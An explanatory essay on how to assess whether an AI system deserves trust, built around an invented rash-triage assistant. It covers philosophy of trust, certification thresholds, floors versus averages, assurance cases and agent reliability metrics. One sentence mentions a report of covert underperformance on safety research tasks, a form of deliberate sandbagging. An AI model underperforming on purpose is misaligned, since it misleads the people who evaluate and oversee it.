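# Judging whether an AI system deserves trust: dependability, privacy and resistance to biased training data

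## What it takes for an AI system to deserve trust

Trustworthy AI is a common name for artificial intelligence systems whose properties give people good reason to depend on them. In 2019 an expert group working for the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements for such systems, covering human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the good of society and the environment, and accountability. Researchers still disagree about what belongs on the list and whether "trust" is the right word for a person's attitude to a machine.

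Three requirements drawn from the guidelines matter most directly to the person using a system, who bears the harm when something goes wrong and can check almost nothing beforehand. The system has to perform acceptably, and fail tolerably, across the situations in which people will use it, which engineers call dependability. The provider has to keep its privacy commitment, meaning its promise about what it will and will not do with personal data, together with whatever enforces that promise. And flaws in the data used to build the system must not lead to unfair results. Dependability comes from the guidelines' heading on robustness and safety, and the privacy commitment from the heading on privacy. Biased data falls under two headings. In its breakdown of the guidelines, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) lists the quality and integrity of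 data under privacy and data governance, and avoiding unfair bias under fairness.

A clinic might offer its patients an AI assistant for triaging rashes. The patient photographs the rash and answers a few questions, and the assistant recommends either an urgent or a routine appointment. The assistant could miss an infection. The photo of the patient's body could end up somewhere they never agreed to. The patient could also get a wrong answer that someone with different skin would not have got.

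### How training works

The core of the invented assistant is a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. The function takes in the pixels of a photo and puts out a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the rash is to be urgent. Nobody writes a rule telling it what an urgent rash looks like. The parameters start out random, so the scores are useless at first.

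The developer then gathers photos that doctors have labelled, runs them through the function and measures how far each score is from its label. If the label is "urgent", which counts as 1, and the score is 0.3, the error is 0.7. An algorithm works out which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this with more photos. After many passes, the scores mostly match the labels. The developer checks the result on a test set of labelled photos held back from training, because a model can score well on its training photos just by storing details specific to them. The language models behind chatbots are first trained in much the same way, but the label is the next word of a text.

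The model learns its behaviour from those examples, and most of the ways it can fail a patient also come from them. Jacovi and colleagues note that a medical classifier can do well on samples that resemble its training set and badly on those with features that were infrequent there. Training also raises a privacy concern, because individual patients' records shape the model's parameters and can leave traces in them. Labels cause a subtler problem. If the doctors tended to mark urgent rashes on dark skin as routine, the model will learn to do the same, because it is trained only to match their labels. If the same doctors labelled the test set, the test will not count this as an error.

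### Trust, trustworthiness and justified trust

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system and its provider when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system and its provider that make this dependence reasonable. Either can exist without the other.

It is easy to make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and too much trust leads them to misuse it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues cite a study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which a clinical tool's interface could raise doctors' confidence in the tool without making the doctors significantly more accurate. *Patients' experiences and perspectives regarding the use of digital technology* reports interviews with heart patients, one of whom would rely on artificial intelligence "blindly", while another was always sceptical of "anything artificial". Neither patient based this view on any system's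 record. Even if the invented triage assistant had passed every test anyone could devise, the second patient would probably still ignore it and wait for the phone line, leaving a good system unused because of too little trust.

Justified trust rests on evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if that evidence weakened. This definition borrows from what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust. A person's trust is warranted, in their sense, if changing the system's actual trustworthiness would change that trust. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust the system, changing how good it really is (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with something that is always right), and measuring trust again. If the invented clinic kept the same screens but switched to a worse model, and patients trusted it just as much, that would show that the model's quality had not caused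 their trust.

A patient who trusts an excellent assistant because of its attractive design has unwarranted trust, even though the assistant will not let the patient down. Sociologists often call any trust that was not betrayed "justified", which would include this patient's. That usage doesn't help people judge a system before anyone depends on it, because it can be applied only afterwards.

Patients cannot inspect a model, so most of their evidence has to come from someone else's evaluation. The paper calls trust based on such evidence "trust in the evaluation scheme", and it requires both a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation. The test data must represent real use, real use must not drift far from the test data, and the evaluation must measure what the user was promised. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* ties the justification of a belief about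 a system to the reliability of the process that formed the belief, and treats trustworthiness as something that changes over time. If an update makes the model worse but the certificate stays on the clinic's wall, patients will trust the model as much as before. The three-step test detects this failure. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether real users' trust follows the evidence. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes the goal as calibrating trust to what a system can do, so that users neither overtrust nor mistrust it.

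### Fitting the requirements to older accounts

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions of dependability. The original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative is the ability to keep the frequency and severity of failures within acceptable limits. The alternative is the one an assessor can use, because someone can set those limits as numbers. Dependability covers availability, reliability, safety, integrity (the absence of improper alterations to the system) and maintainability, and the specification has to name the environment of use. The dependability requirement for an AI system is already close to this.

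Privacy fits less well into the 2004 taxonomy, which places confidentiality under security and defines it as the absence of unauthorised disclosure. Suppose the invented provider promises never to train new models on patients' photos, but its staff then do so with management's full approval. The provider has broken its promise without any unauthorised disclosure.

In the taxonomy, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the intended function. This distinction is useful for biased data because a trained model's labelled examples largely serve as its specification. If the labels understate the urgency of conditions on dark skin, the model can match them closely and still fail the patient.

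The standard account of trust between people comes from organisational research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and traces it to three beliefs about that party: ability (competence in the relevant domain), benevolence (wishing the truster well) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). Ability corresponds fairly well to dependability, and integrity to the privacy commitment. Benevolence is harder to match to resistance to biased training data. A provider that wished all its patients well would look for skewed labels, but goodwill does not remove them, and the provider could still release a biased model. Resistance to biased data is at least as much a matter of ability, when ability is judged by which patients the system works well for.

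Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that scholars use "trustworthiness" both for a real attribute of the trusted party and for the truster's perception of it. The paper lists the 1995 model among works that use the word for the perception. An assessor needs to judge the attribute, since a better interface alone can change the perception.

Jacovi and colleagues give the broadest account of trust. They argue that trust in an AI system is always trust in a contract, meaning an explicit or implicit commitment about what the system will do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. Even trust in a model's accuracy depends on a contract. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. If it is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 10% of the other, users who know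 which half is which can sensibly depend on it for the first half. A person can also hold trust and distrust at the same time. The paper quotes Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. A patient might, on good evidence, trust the invented assistant to read photos and distrust its provider to delete them.

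The contract frame also partly answers a complaint by Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, that people who publish lists of criteria for trustworthy AI never explain why meeting them makes a system, or the organisation behind it, trustworthy. Under the contract frame, meeting the criteria would make the system or organisation trustworthy because users depend on these particular things and have been led to expect them. The frame doesn't answer a different complaint from Mehrotra and colleagues, who reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that technical precision often crowded out social and ethical questions, including who gets to define trustworthiness. A contract that the provider drafts alone is open to the same objection.

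### Three different kinds of claim

Dependability is a pattern of behaviour, so an assessor can test the hypothetical assistant on photos from many situations, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail on similar photos later.

A privacy commitment is a promise about future conduct, and a provider with a spotless record could still sell personal data later. Its record is some evidence that it will keep its promise, but the assessor also has to ask what would stop it from breaking that promise, such as a technical limit on what training can reveal about one person, a contract with penalties, or deletion that an outsider can verify.

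Resistance to biased training data, or data-bias robustness, depends on how a model was trained. A prediction is robust in this sense if it would stay the same under every specified plausible bias in the training data. Judging this involves models that may never have been built. For example, would a patient have received the same advice if the doctors had labelled fifty photos differently? Two models could give identical answers on every photo and still differ in robustness, because they came from different data or training procedures. Running the finished models more often cannot reveal this difference, so the assessor needs access to the training data and the training method, both of which the provider usually holds.

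A popular way to check users' understanding of a model is to see whether they can predict its output case by case. Jacovi and colleagues write that this method does not clarify contracts that are invisible in single cases, such as privacy or properties of a large set of predictions.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would object to applying the vocabulary of trust to AI systems, because they distinguish trust from reliance. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley gives the example of campers who rely on a tent to keep them dry. If it leaks, they should not resent the tent, though they might well resent the person who promised to mend it before the trip. On this view, trust is reliance plus something that makes betrayal possible, but philosophers disagree about what that extra element is. For Annette Baier, it is the other person's goodwill, according to the Internet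 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) uses the distinction between trust and reliance to argue against calling AI trustworthy. In Ryan's analysis, a person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent, is vulnerable to it, may feel betrayed by it, and sees it as acting from goodwill or a sense of obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it feels nothing towards the user and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. Users can only predict its behaviour from past performance, which Ryan counts as reliance. Ryan also argues that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. The argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, so it would apply to the rash assistant but leaves open whether more general systems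 can be trusted.

Some philosophers think people can trust machines, not just rely on them. *Trustworthy AI*, a set of replies to commentators, observes that people think they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. Anyone who holds that they are all mistaken needs to explain why people make that mistake. The example is only weak evidence, since Hawley concedes that everyday speech distinguishes trust from reliance only loosely. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp make a more constructive proposal, described in *Beyond the algorithm*. On their account, an AI system has obligations that derive from its functions, both those its designers intended and those established by a history of successful performance, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil them.

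Hawley's own account of trust offers a solution that does not require software to have obligations. As Tallant (2022) describes it in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, trusting a person with a task means believing that she is committed to it and relying on her to honour that commitment. Distrusting her means believing she is committed but not relying on her to honour the commitment. Suppose a colleague habitually brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but does not trust her to provide lunch, because she never committed to doing so. If the two plan their meals together and she turns up empty-handed, it starts to look like a betrayal. Hawley allows commitments to be implicit or explicit, and to come with a role.

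In the invented clinic, this splits "trust in the assistant" into reliance and trust. The patient relies on the software, which has made no commitments. The patient trusts the provider to meet its commitments that the assistant works on ordinary phone photos, that the photos go nowhere else, and that somebody checked the labels. Ryan similarly says that eBay users rely on the website and trust the company. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches this distinction by a different argument, that institutions can respond to being trusted and narrow AI cannot. Hawley's version has the practical advantage of setting motives aside. Patients can still trust a provider that protects photos only because it fears a fine, and an assessor can examine commitments far more easily than motives.

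Hawley found one of the gaps in this reply. Writing about groups and organisations, Hawley argued that talk of reliable companies would serve most of the purposes for which people now talk of trustworthy ones. If so, moving trust from the machine to the provider may just move reliance from one object to another. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, answers that organisations have commitments and can act on them, so the distinction between trust and reliance applies to them too. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to escape punishment, for example, but nobody would say that the politician trusts the courts. Bennett's answer seems good enough for a company that publishes a privacy promise, though Bennett accepts that anger at a company may not be the kind of resentment people feel towards each other.

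Competence is a bigger problem for Hawley's definition. Tallant describes a host who has ordered food for an important dinner and then learns that the delivery company is sincere but incompetent. It is too late to change plans, so the host keeps relying on the company, whose commitment is not in doubt. Hawley's definition counts this as trust, but it plainly isn't. Tallant therefore adds a requirement that the host believe the company would deliver if called upon. Asgarinia (2024), in *Adopting trust as an ex post approach to privacy*, likewise makes competence a condition of trustworthiness when a person uses AI to draw conclusions from shared data. AI providers are especially prone to this failing because they can sincerely promise fair results from a model whose training data they have never examined closely. The model therefore needs testing even when people trust its provider.

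The commitment view also does not settle who has promised what. The hypothetical assistant might involve a clinic, a software company, the supplier of an underlying model and a firm that hired doctors to label photos, and the patient may have heard of only the clinic. Users can believe in commitments that nobody made. If the provider never said whether the assistant handles children's rashes, a parent may assume that it does. If the advice then turns out to be wrong, there is no promise to hold anyone to.

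## Stating the claim to be certified

An assessor testing the hypothetical rash assistant first has to replace "this AI is trustworthy" with claims that could turn out to be false, because no test result can support a claim that none could refute. Published ethics principles have the same weakness. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) point out in *Implementing Responsible AI* that such principles are too general to guide the people building a system, and that developers may simply let one principle override another when the two conflict.

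### How vague claims go wrong

IntelliVision, a US company, advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and that the "millions" of faces in the training data were images of about 100,000 people, plus computer-made variants. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the bias charge but declined to define bias. He noted that the word could refer to unequal error rates, to the developers' intentions or to how carefully they trained the system. IntelliVision had not told customers which it meant, so in Ferguson's view it had to be able to back every reasonable reading, and its software failed the one about error rates. On this reasoning, a vague claim commits a seller to more than a precise one would.

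Adding a number doesn't necessarily make a claim clear. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI-written patient summaries to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the AI made up. A hospital would need to know whether the rate is per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 sentences, and who decides what is severe. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. The settlement requires Pieces to disclose what any such metric means and how it arrived at the figure, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

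The choice of denominator can greatly change a miss rate. In the UK, only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, according to *Committee discussion* by NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies. At that rate, 1,000 referrals would include about 60 cancers. If a tool missed 30 of them, its maker could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 3% of referrals, although the tool had missed half the cancers.

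### The invented certificate

The provider trained the invented assistant on 50,000 patient records, 5,000 of them from patients with dark skin. To earn its certificate, the assistant and its provider must meet four requirements:

- In each of 20 scenarios, the assistant gives a routine recommendation to fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent rashes. This is the dangerous-miss rate. A scenario is a named class of situations, such as blurred photos.
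- The provider trains the model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the result. Epsilon, the number that sets the limit, is at most 1, and smaller values protect more.
- The provider deletes every photo after 30 days.
- The error gap between patients with light skin and patients with dark skin is at most 2 percentage points.

The error gap has to include every wrong recommendation, including urgent appointments for harmless rashes. If it included only dangerous misses, the fourth requirement would add nothing to the first. Suppose one urgent rash in ten is on dark skin. Even if every miss that the first requirement allows fell on those patients, the assistant would miss fewer than 1% of their urgent rashes, so the gap would be well within the 2-point limit.

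Even with that definition, the list is incomplete. An assistant that called every rash urgent would have no dangerous misses, and if urgent rashes were equally common in both groups, its error gap would be zero. Real devices can lean this way. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* reports that DermaSensor, a device authorised in the United States, caught 95.5% of cancers in its main trial but correctly cleared only 20.7% of harmless lesions. A clinic drafting a real certificate would also cap needless urgent appointments.

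### Scope and expiry

The requirements apply to different things. Epsilon describes how the provider trained the model. Dangerous misses depend on the whole product, including the questions patients answer and the score at which the assistant recommends an urgent appointment. If the clinic raised that cutoff from 0.2 to 0.5, the same model would miss more infections. Deletion depends on the provider. A certificate that covered only the model would leave out most of what the patient depends on.

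The assessor also has to name the users. For example, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) recommends one product, an AI system called DERM, for adults whose doctors have referred them urgently with suspected skin cancer. It adds a condition for people with skin types V and VI, the darkest on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Daly, founder of the company that makes DERM, notes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that a dermatologist should review these patients after the AI assessment.

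Narrowing a claim makes it easier to meet, and this can be honest. Sanderson and colleagues observe that developers of medical AI may have to restrict a system to one ethnic group because they lack good data on others. However, the invented provider could also meet the fourth requirement by excluding everyone with dark skin. The certificate would then be true, but the excluded patients would have no assistant. The NICE condition is better because it keeps those patients in the service and adds a human check.

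The same care applies to scenarios. Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position* that a test result holds for the conditions tested and should be reported with them. If none of the 20 scenarios involves children's rashes, the assessor should write that on the certificate, where a parent will see it.

Finally, a claim needs a version and an end. NICE's recommendation of DERM runs for three years while the NHS gathers more evidence, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. A date alone is too weak for software, which may change the week after the test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends listing the changes and observations that should trigger a restriction or a new assessment. For the rash assistant, these might include:

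- a retrained model
- a new cutoff or questionnaire
- a broken deletion promise
- evidence that the doctors mislabelled photos

Even if the model is left alone, the claim can stop being true because patients and their phones change. Gilda and Gilda suggest treating expired evidence as "uncertain, not disproved". They concede that developers could rerun an old test just to get a fresh date.

### Averages and floors

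Suppose an assessor scores two systems from 0 to 1 on each property. The first gets 0.99 for dependability, 0.95 for privacy and 0.40 for resistance to biased data. The second gets 0.78 on all three. Both average 0.78, but the first fails badly on resistance to biased data.

Giving the critical property more weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average of two or more properties, a system can score higher overall while being worse on the critical one. Let the critical property have weight *w*. System A scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else, for a total of 1 − *w*. System B scores *b* on everything, for a total of *b*. A scores higher whenever *b* is less than 1 − *w*. With three equal weights, A's total is 0.67, so it beats a system that scores 0.6 throughout.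 If *w* rises to 0.9, A's total drops to 0.1, and it still beats a system that scores below 0.1 throughout.

The alternative is a floor, a minimum that a system must meet on one property whatever its results on the others. All four of the invented requirements work this way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the same approach for AI agents, calling it "a gate, not a score", partly because different failures call for different responses. The clinic would retrain the model if it missed infections and confront the provider if photos weren't deleted, but it couldn't tell from an overall score of 0.78 which to do.

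Floors also avoid the need for a common scale, because the assessor can set each minimum in its own units. Nobody knows how many days of photo storage are worth one point of error gap. Taking a system's lowest score, which some evaluators prefer to averaging, still requires a common scale. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 language models on a public leaderboard by their average over ten tests and again by their lowest score, and the two top fives had no model in common. But the lowest scores tended to come from a translation test on which even good systems score far below 1, so part of the reshuffling may reflect how harshly that test is scored.

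There is also a moral objection to offsetting, because the gains and losses often fall on different people. A patient with dark skin whose infection goes unnoticed does not benefit from the assistant's excellent record on light skin.

One reason to allow offsetting is that every available option may fall short somewhere. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* compared DERM with dermatologists in an NHS hospital department. DERM caught 95.3% of the real cases and the dermatologists 88.5%, but only 46.5% of DERM's alarms were correct, against 62.1% of the dermatologists'. A hospital that set floors of 95% and 60% on these two measures would have to reject both, leaving no one to diagnose its patients. The invented floor on dangerous misses, which allows only 1 in 1,000, is stricter still. DERM missed about 47 in 1,000 real cases, and although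 sorting rashes is a different task, such a limit might rule out every system on the market.

A score that lets strong results offset weak ones need not be a plain average. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) criticises averaging for ignoring what users care about and derives the weights from their preferences. *AgentAudit* (2026) also uses a weighted score, but caps it at 30 out of 100 if any of three critical parts scores 29.9 or less. The cap penalises very low scores, but a score of 31 for security would not trigger it.

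*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compared several rules for combining three grades given to an audit. Averaging the grades greatly overstated how much assurance the audit provided. Taking the lowest grade and multiplying the grades both rarely overstated it, and multiplying ranked audits slightly better. So there is good evidence against averaging, but much less evidence for any particular replacement.

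Floors seem right for certificates, and offsetting seems right for choices between options. An assessor who certifies the assistant states that it meets a standard, and one bad failure makes that statement false. A clinic choosing between the assistant, a phone line and a long wait has to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each. If no option meets every floor, the clinic can still use the best one without a certificate, tell patients where it falls short and add a human check there.

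### Building an assurance case

Meeting a required minimum in a test is evidence, but someone still has to explain why it supports the claim. An assurance case is a structured argument that gives this explanation. The best-known kind is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes three layers: a top-level claim, intermediate claims that make it more specific, and evidence. Its example is an AI tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes are at risk of high blood pressure. The top-level claim is that the tool is fair. The intermediate claims narrow this, first to not discriminating against patients and then to not discriminating against marginalised sub-groups. Evidence can include error measures and records of who took part in the design.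 The tool's developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records for training and testing. An accuracy figure from those records wouldn't show whether the patients left out were different, so the selection needs a separate argument.

For the rash assistant, the top-level claim might be that version 1.0, as the clinic has set it up, is fit to sort adult patients' rashes into urgent and routine for the next 12 months. Four claims would support it.

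| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous misses in each scenario | Test results for all 20 scenarios | Test photos resemble patients' photos, and their labels are right |
| Epsilon of at most 1 | Training code and logs | The provider used that code for the version on offer |
| No photos kept beyond 30 days | Deletion logs and an outsider's search of storage and backups | No copies exist elsewhere |
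| Error gap of at most 2 points | Error counts for each skin-tone group | Labels are equally reliable for both groups |

The first and last rows both depend on the doctors' labels, so skewed labels could undermine both, even though the rows look like separate support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for such shared assumptions. The table also doesn't show that the four claims together establish "fit". Someone has to argue that they do, and the missing limit on false alarms suggests that they don't.

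Assurance cases can turn into what safety engineers call "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for building their cases after development and basing them mostly on tests that found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step. They also discuss an objection by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases harm people's thinking and developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that building a proper case involves gathering evidence about risks from the start. This fairly describes good practice, but developers can still build cases badly.

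Keeping the argument current is also difficult. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system whose changes people manage, while AI systems may change too fast for anyone to maintain the argument by hand. If the rash assistant's provider released an update every week, the clinic would have to recheck the affected rows weekly or refuse most updates.

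### Who should set the thresholds

The limits of 1 in 1,000 and 2 percentage points are judgements about how much harm is acceptable and who should bear it, and cannot be derived from mathematics alone. That is a reason to ask the people affected.

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 US adults about automated decisions on prison sentences, mortgages, hiring and health insurance. Participants chose between packages that combined different levels of accuracy and fairness. For hiring, these ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. Between 68% and 80% chose accuracy over fairness, depending on the setting.

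When participants had to choose between fairness and privacy, the majority's choice depended on the setting, so a clinic can't reuse thresholds set for a bank. Most chose fairness in hiring (76%) and prison sentencing (63%), but privacy in mortgages (60%) and insurance (54%). The privacy risk was that an employee could find out whether a person's sensitive data had been used in training. The kind of information seems to have mattered. In the hiring example it was a criminal record, which some participants thought employers should know about anyway, and in the insurance example it was mental health.

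The study doesn't show that patients would accept a large error gap in exchange for accuracy. Favouring brunettes is a much milder example of bias than missing infections on dark skin, and some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another. The completely fair option also came with highly incorrect results, which is a worse trade-off than most real systems would involve.

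Polling the clinic's patients would help, but if nine in ten had light skin, a simple majority vote would repeat the problem with averages. Patients with dark skin should have their own say over the error gap, since they are the ones likely to suffer from it. Kaas and colleagues recommend involving patients and clinicians from the earliest design stage. Clinicians know what a missed infection can lead to, and the assessor knows which limits a test could check. The provider can advise on what is feasible but shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Everyone should agree on the thresholds before seeing any results, because otherwise it is too easy to settle on whatever the assistant achieved.

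## Testing dependability across scenarios

With the limits agreed, the assessor can start testing the first requirement for the invented rash assistant, which is a rate of dangerous misses below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 scenarios. A single accuracy figure from one run of the test set is not enough, because the assessor cannot tell from it whether the same patient would get the same answer tomorrow, whether the errors cluster on one kind of photo, or how much harm they would do.

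A fuller test has six steps:

1. List the scenarios, starting from how patients will use the assistant (old phones, bad light, a relative typing the answers) and from the ways similar systems have failed.
2. Run every case several times with nothing changed.
3. Reword the patient's answers and change the format of the incoming data, keeping the meaning the same.
4. Cause faults on purpose, such as a connection that drops during an upload.
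5. Compare the confidence the assistant states with how often it is right.
6. Grade each failure by the harm it could cause.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this procedure to AI agents, systems that act through software tools to do things like search the web or change a booking.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries judge reliability, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics.

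| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Over repeated runs of one task: whether the outcome is the same, whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changes of data format, and rewording |
| Predictability | How well stated confidence matches success (calibration), how well it separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), and a combination of the two (the Brier score) |
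| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The authors tested each model on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. They used a subset of 165 questions from GAIA, which call for web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The authors used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks made most agents look better calibrated, since an agent that is sure of a right answer loses marks when the answer key is wrong.

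Every agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. Results still varied, probably because of rounding differences and changing server load. The researchers also had an older model, GPT-4o, rewrite each task in five ways, with the kinds of typos, abbreviations and half-sentences that real users write. In the fault tests, one tool call in five met a simulated fault, usually a timeout or a server error. In the format tests, a departure time of 14:00:00 might appear as 2:00 PM under a renamed heading. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o graded any rule violations in the record of the run.

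### The same task five times

Suppose an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task. Its pass-or-fail results have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's consistency score:

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the average of this score over all tasks. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent with this success rate may seem dependable, but it has only a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of succeeding five times in a row, so it will fail at least once in five attempts about 41% of the time. It also has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a developer who reports the best of five can make the same agent look almost perfect.

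The score measures how consistent an agent's results are, whether or not they are correct. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time also scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1. Consistency is still useful because it makes failures easier to trace. Suppose two assistants each get 80% of photos right. The first is right every time on eight photos out of ten and wrong every time on the other two. It scores 1, and its developer can find the two photos it gets wrong and work out what they have in common. The second is right on 80% of its attempts at every photo. It scores 0.36, and its developer has no particular kind of photo to improve it on or keep away from it.

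Five runs give a rough estimate that tends to be slightly too high. The observed success rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Over many five-run tests, a task with a true success rate of 90% would average a score of 0.71 instead of 0.64, and a task that the agent solves half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, an early version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task whose five results were not identical, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

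With the corrected formula, the agents on the dashboard score between 0.55 and 0.87. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

Testers could check the invented assistant's consistency by asking volunteers to photograph the same rash five times, on different phones and in different rooms, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. This would be more useful than rerunning one file, since patients don't send the same file twice. An image model gives practically the same score every time it receives the same file, so rerunning it would produce a consistency near 1 and show very little.

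### New wording and broken tools

The robustness score is an agent's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. An agent that fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.75. Tool faults and format changes lowered most agents' accuracy only a little. Rewording requests lowered it more. Strangely, many agents could handle a failing server but not a casually typed request. The effect of rewording also varied a lot between models.

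Rewording hardly affected most recent models on τ-bench, but it made several markedly worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline desk in τ-bench offers few valid actions, so a slightly misread request still leads to the right one, whereas a slight misreading at the start of a web search can misdirect the whole search. The rash assistant can make only two recommendations, so it is more like the airline desk. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that the quality of one model's work also varied with how a task was framed.

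### Stated confidence

A well-calibrated assistant is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Calibration was measured by sorting answers into bands by stated confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its success rate, with more weight given to bands containing more answers. A band with an average confidence of 90% and a success rate of 55% has a gap of 35 percentage points.

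An assistant can be well calibrated without helping a clinic decide which photos a doctor should look at. Suppose it is right on 90% of photos and states 90% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor could not use that figure to find the errors. For that, the clinic needs discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting.

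The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The authors subtract this average from 1 so that higher scores are better. The assistant that always states 90% would score 0.91. One that stated 99% when right and 10% when wrong would score 0.999.

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, although almost every agent remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the dashboard solves 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination is only 0.54, so a clinic that used its confidence to pick out cases for a doctor would do barely better than picking at random.

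Confident mistakes can be expensive. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages.

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The study excludes safety from this average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare catastrophe. The same reasoning favours requiring minimum scores in a certificate.

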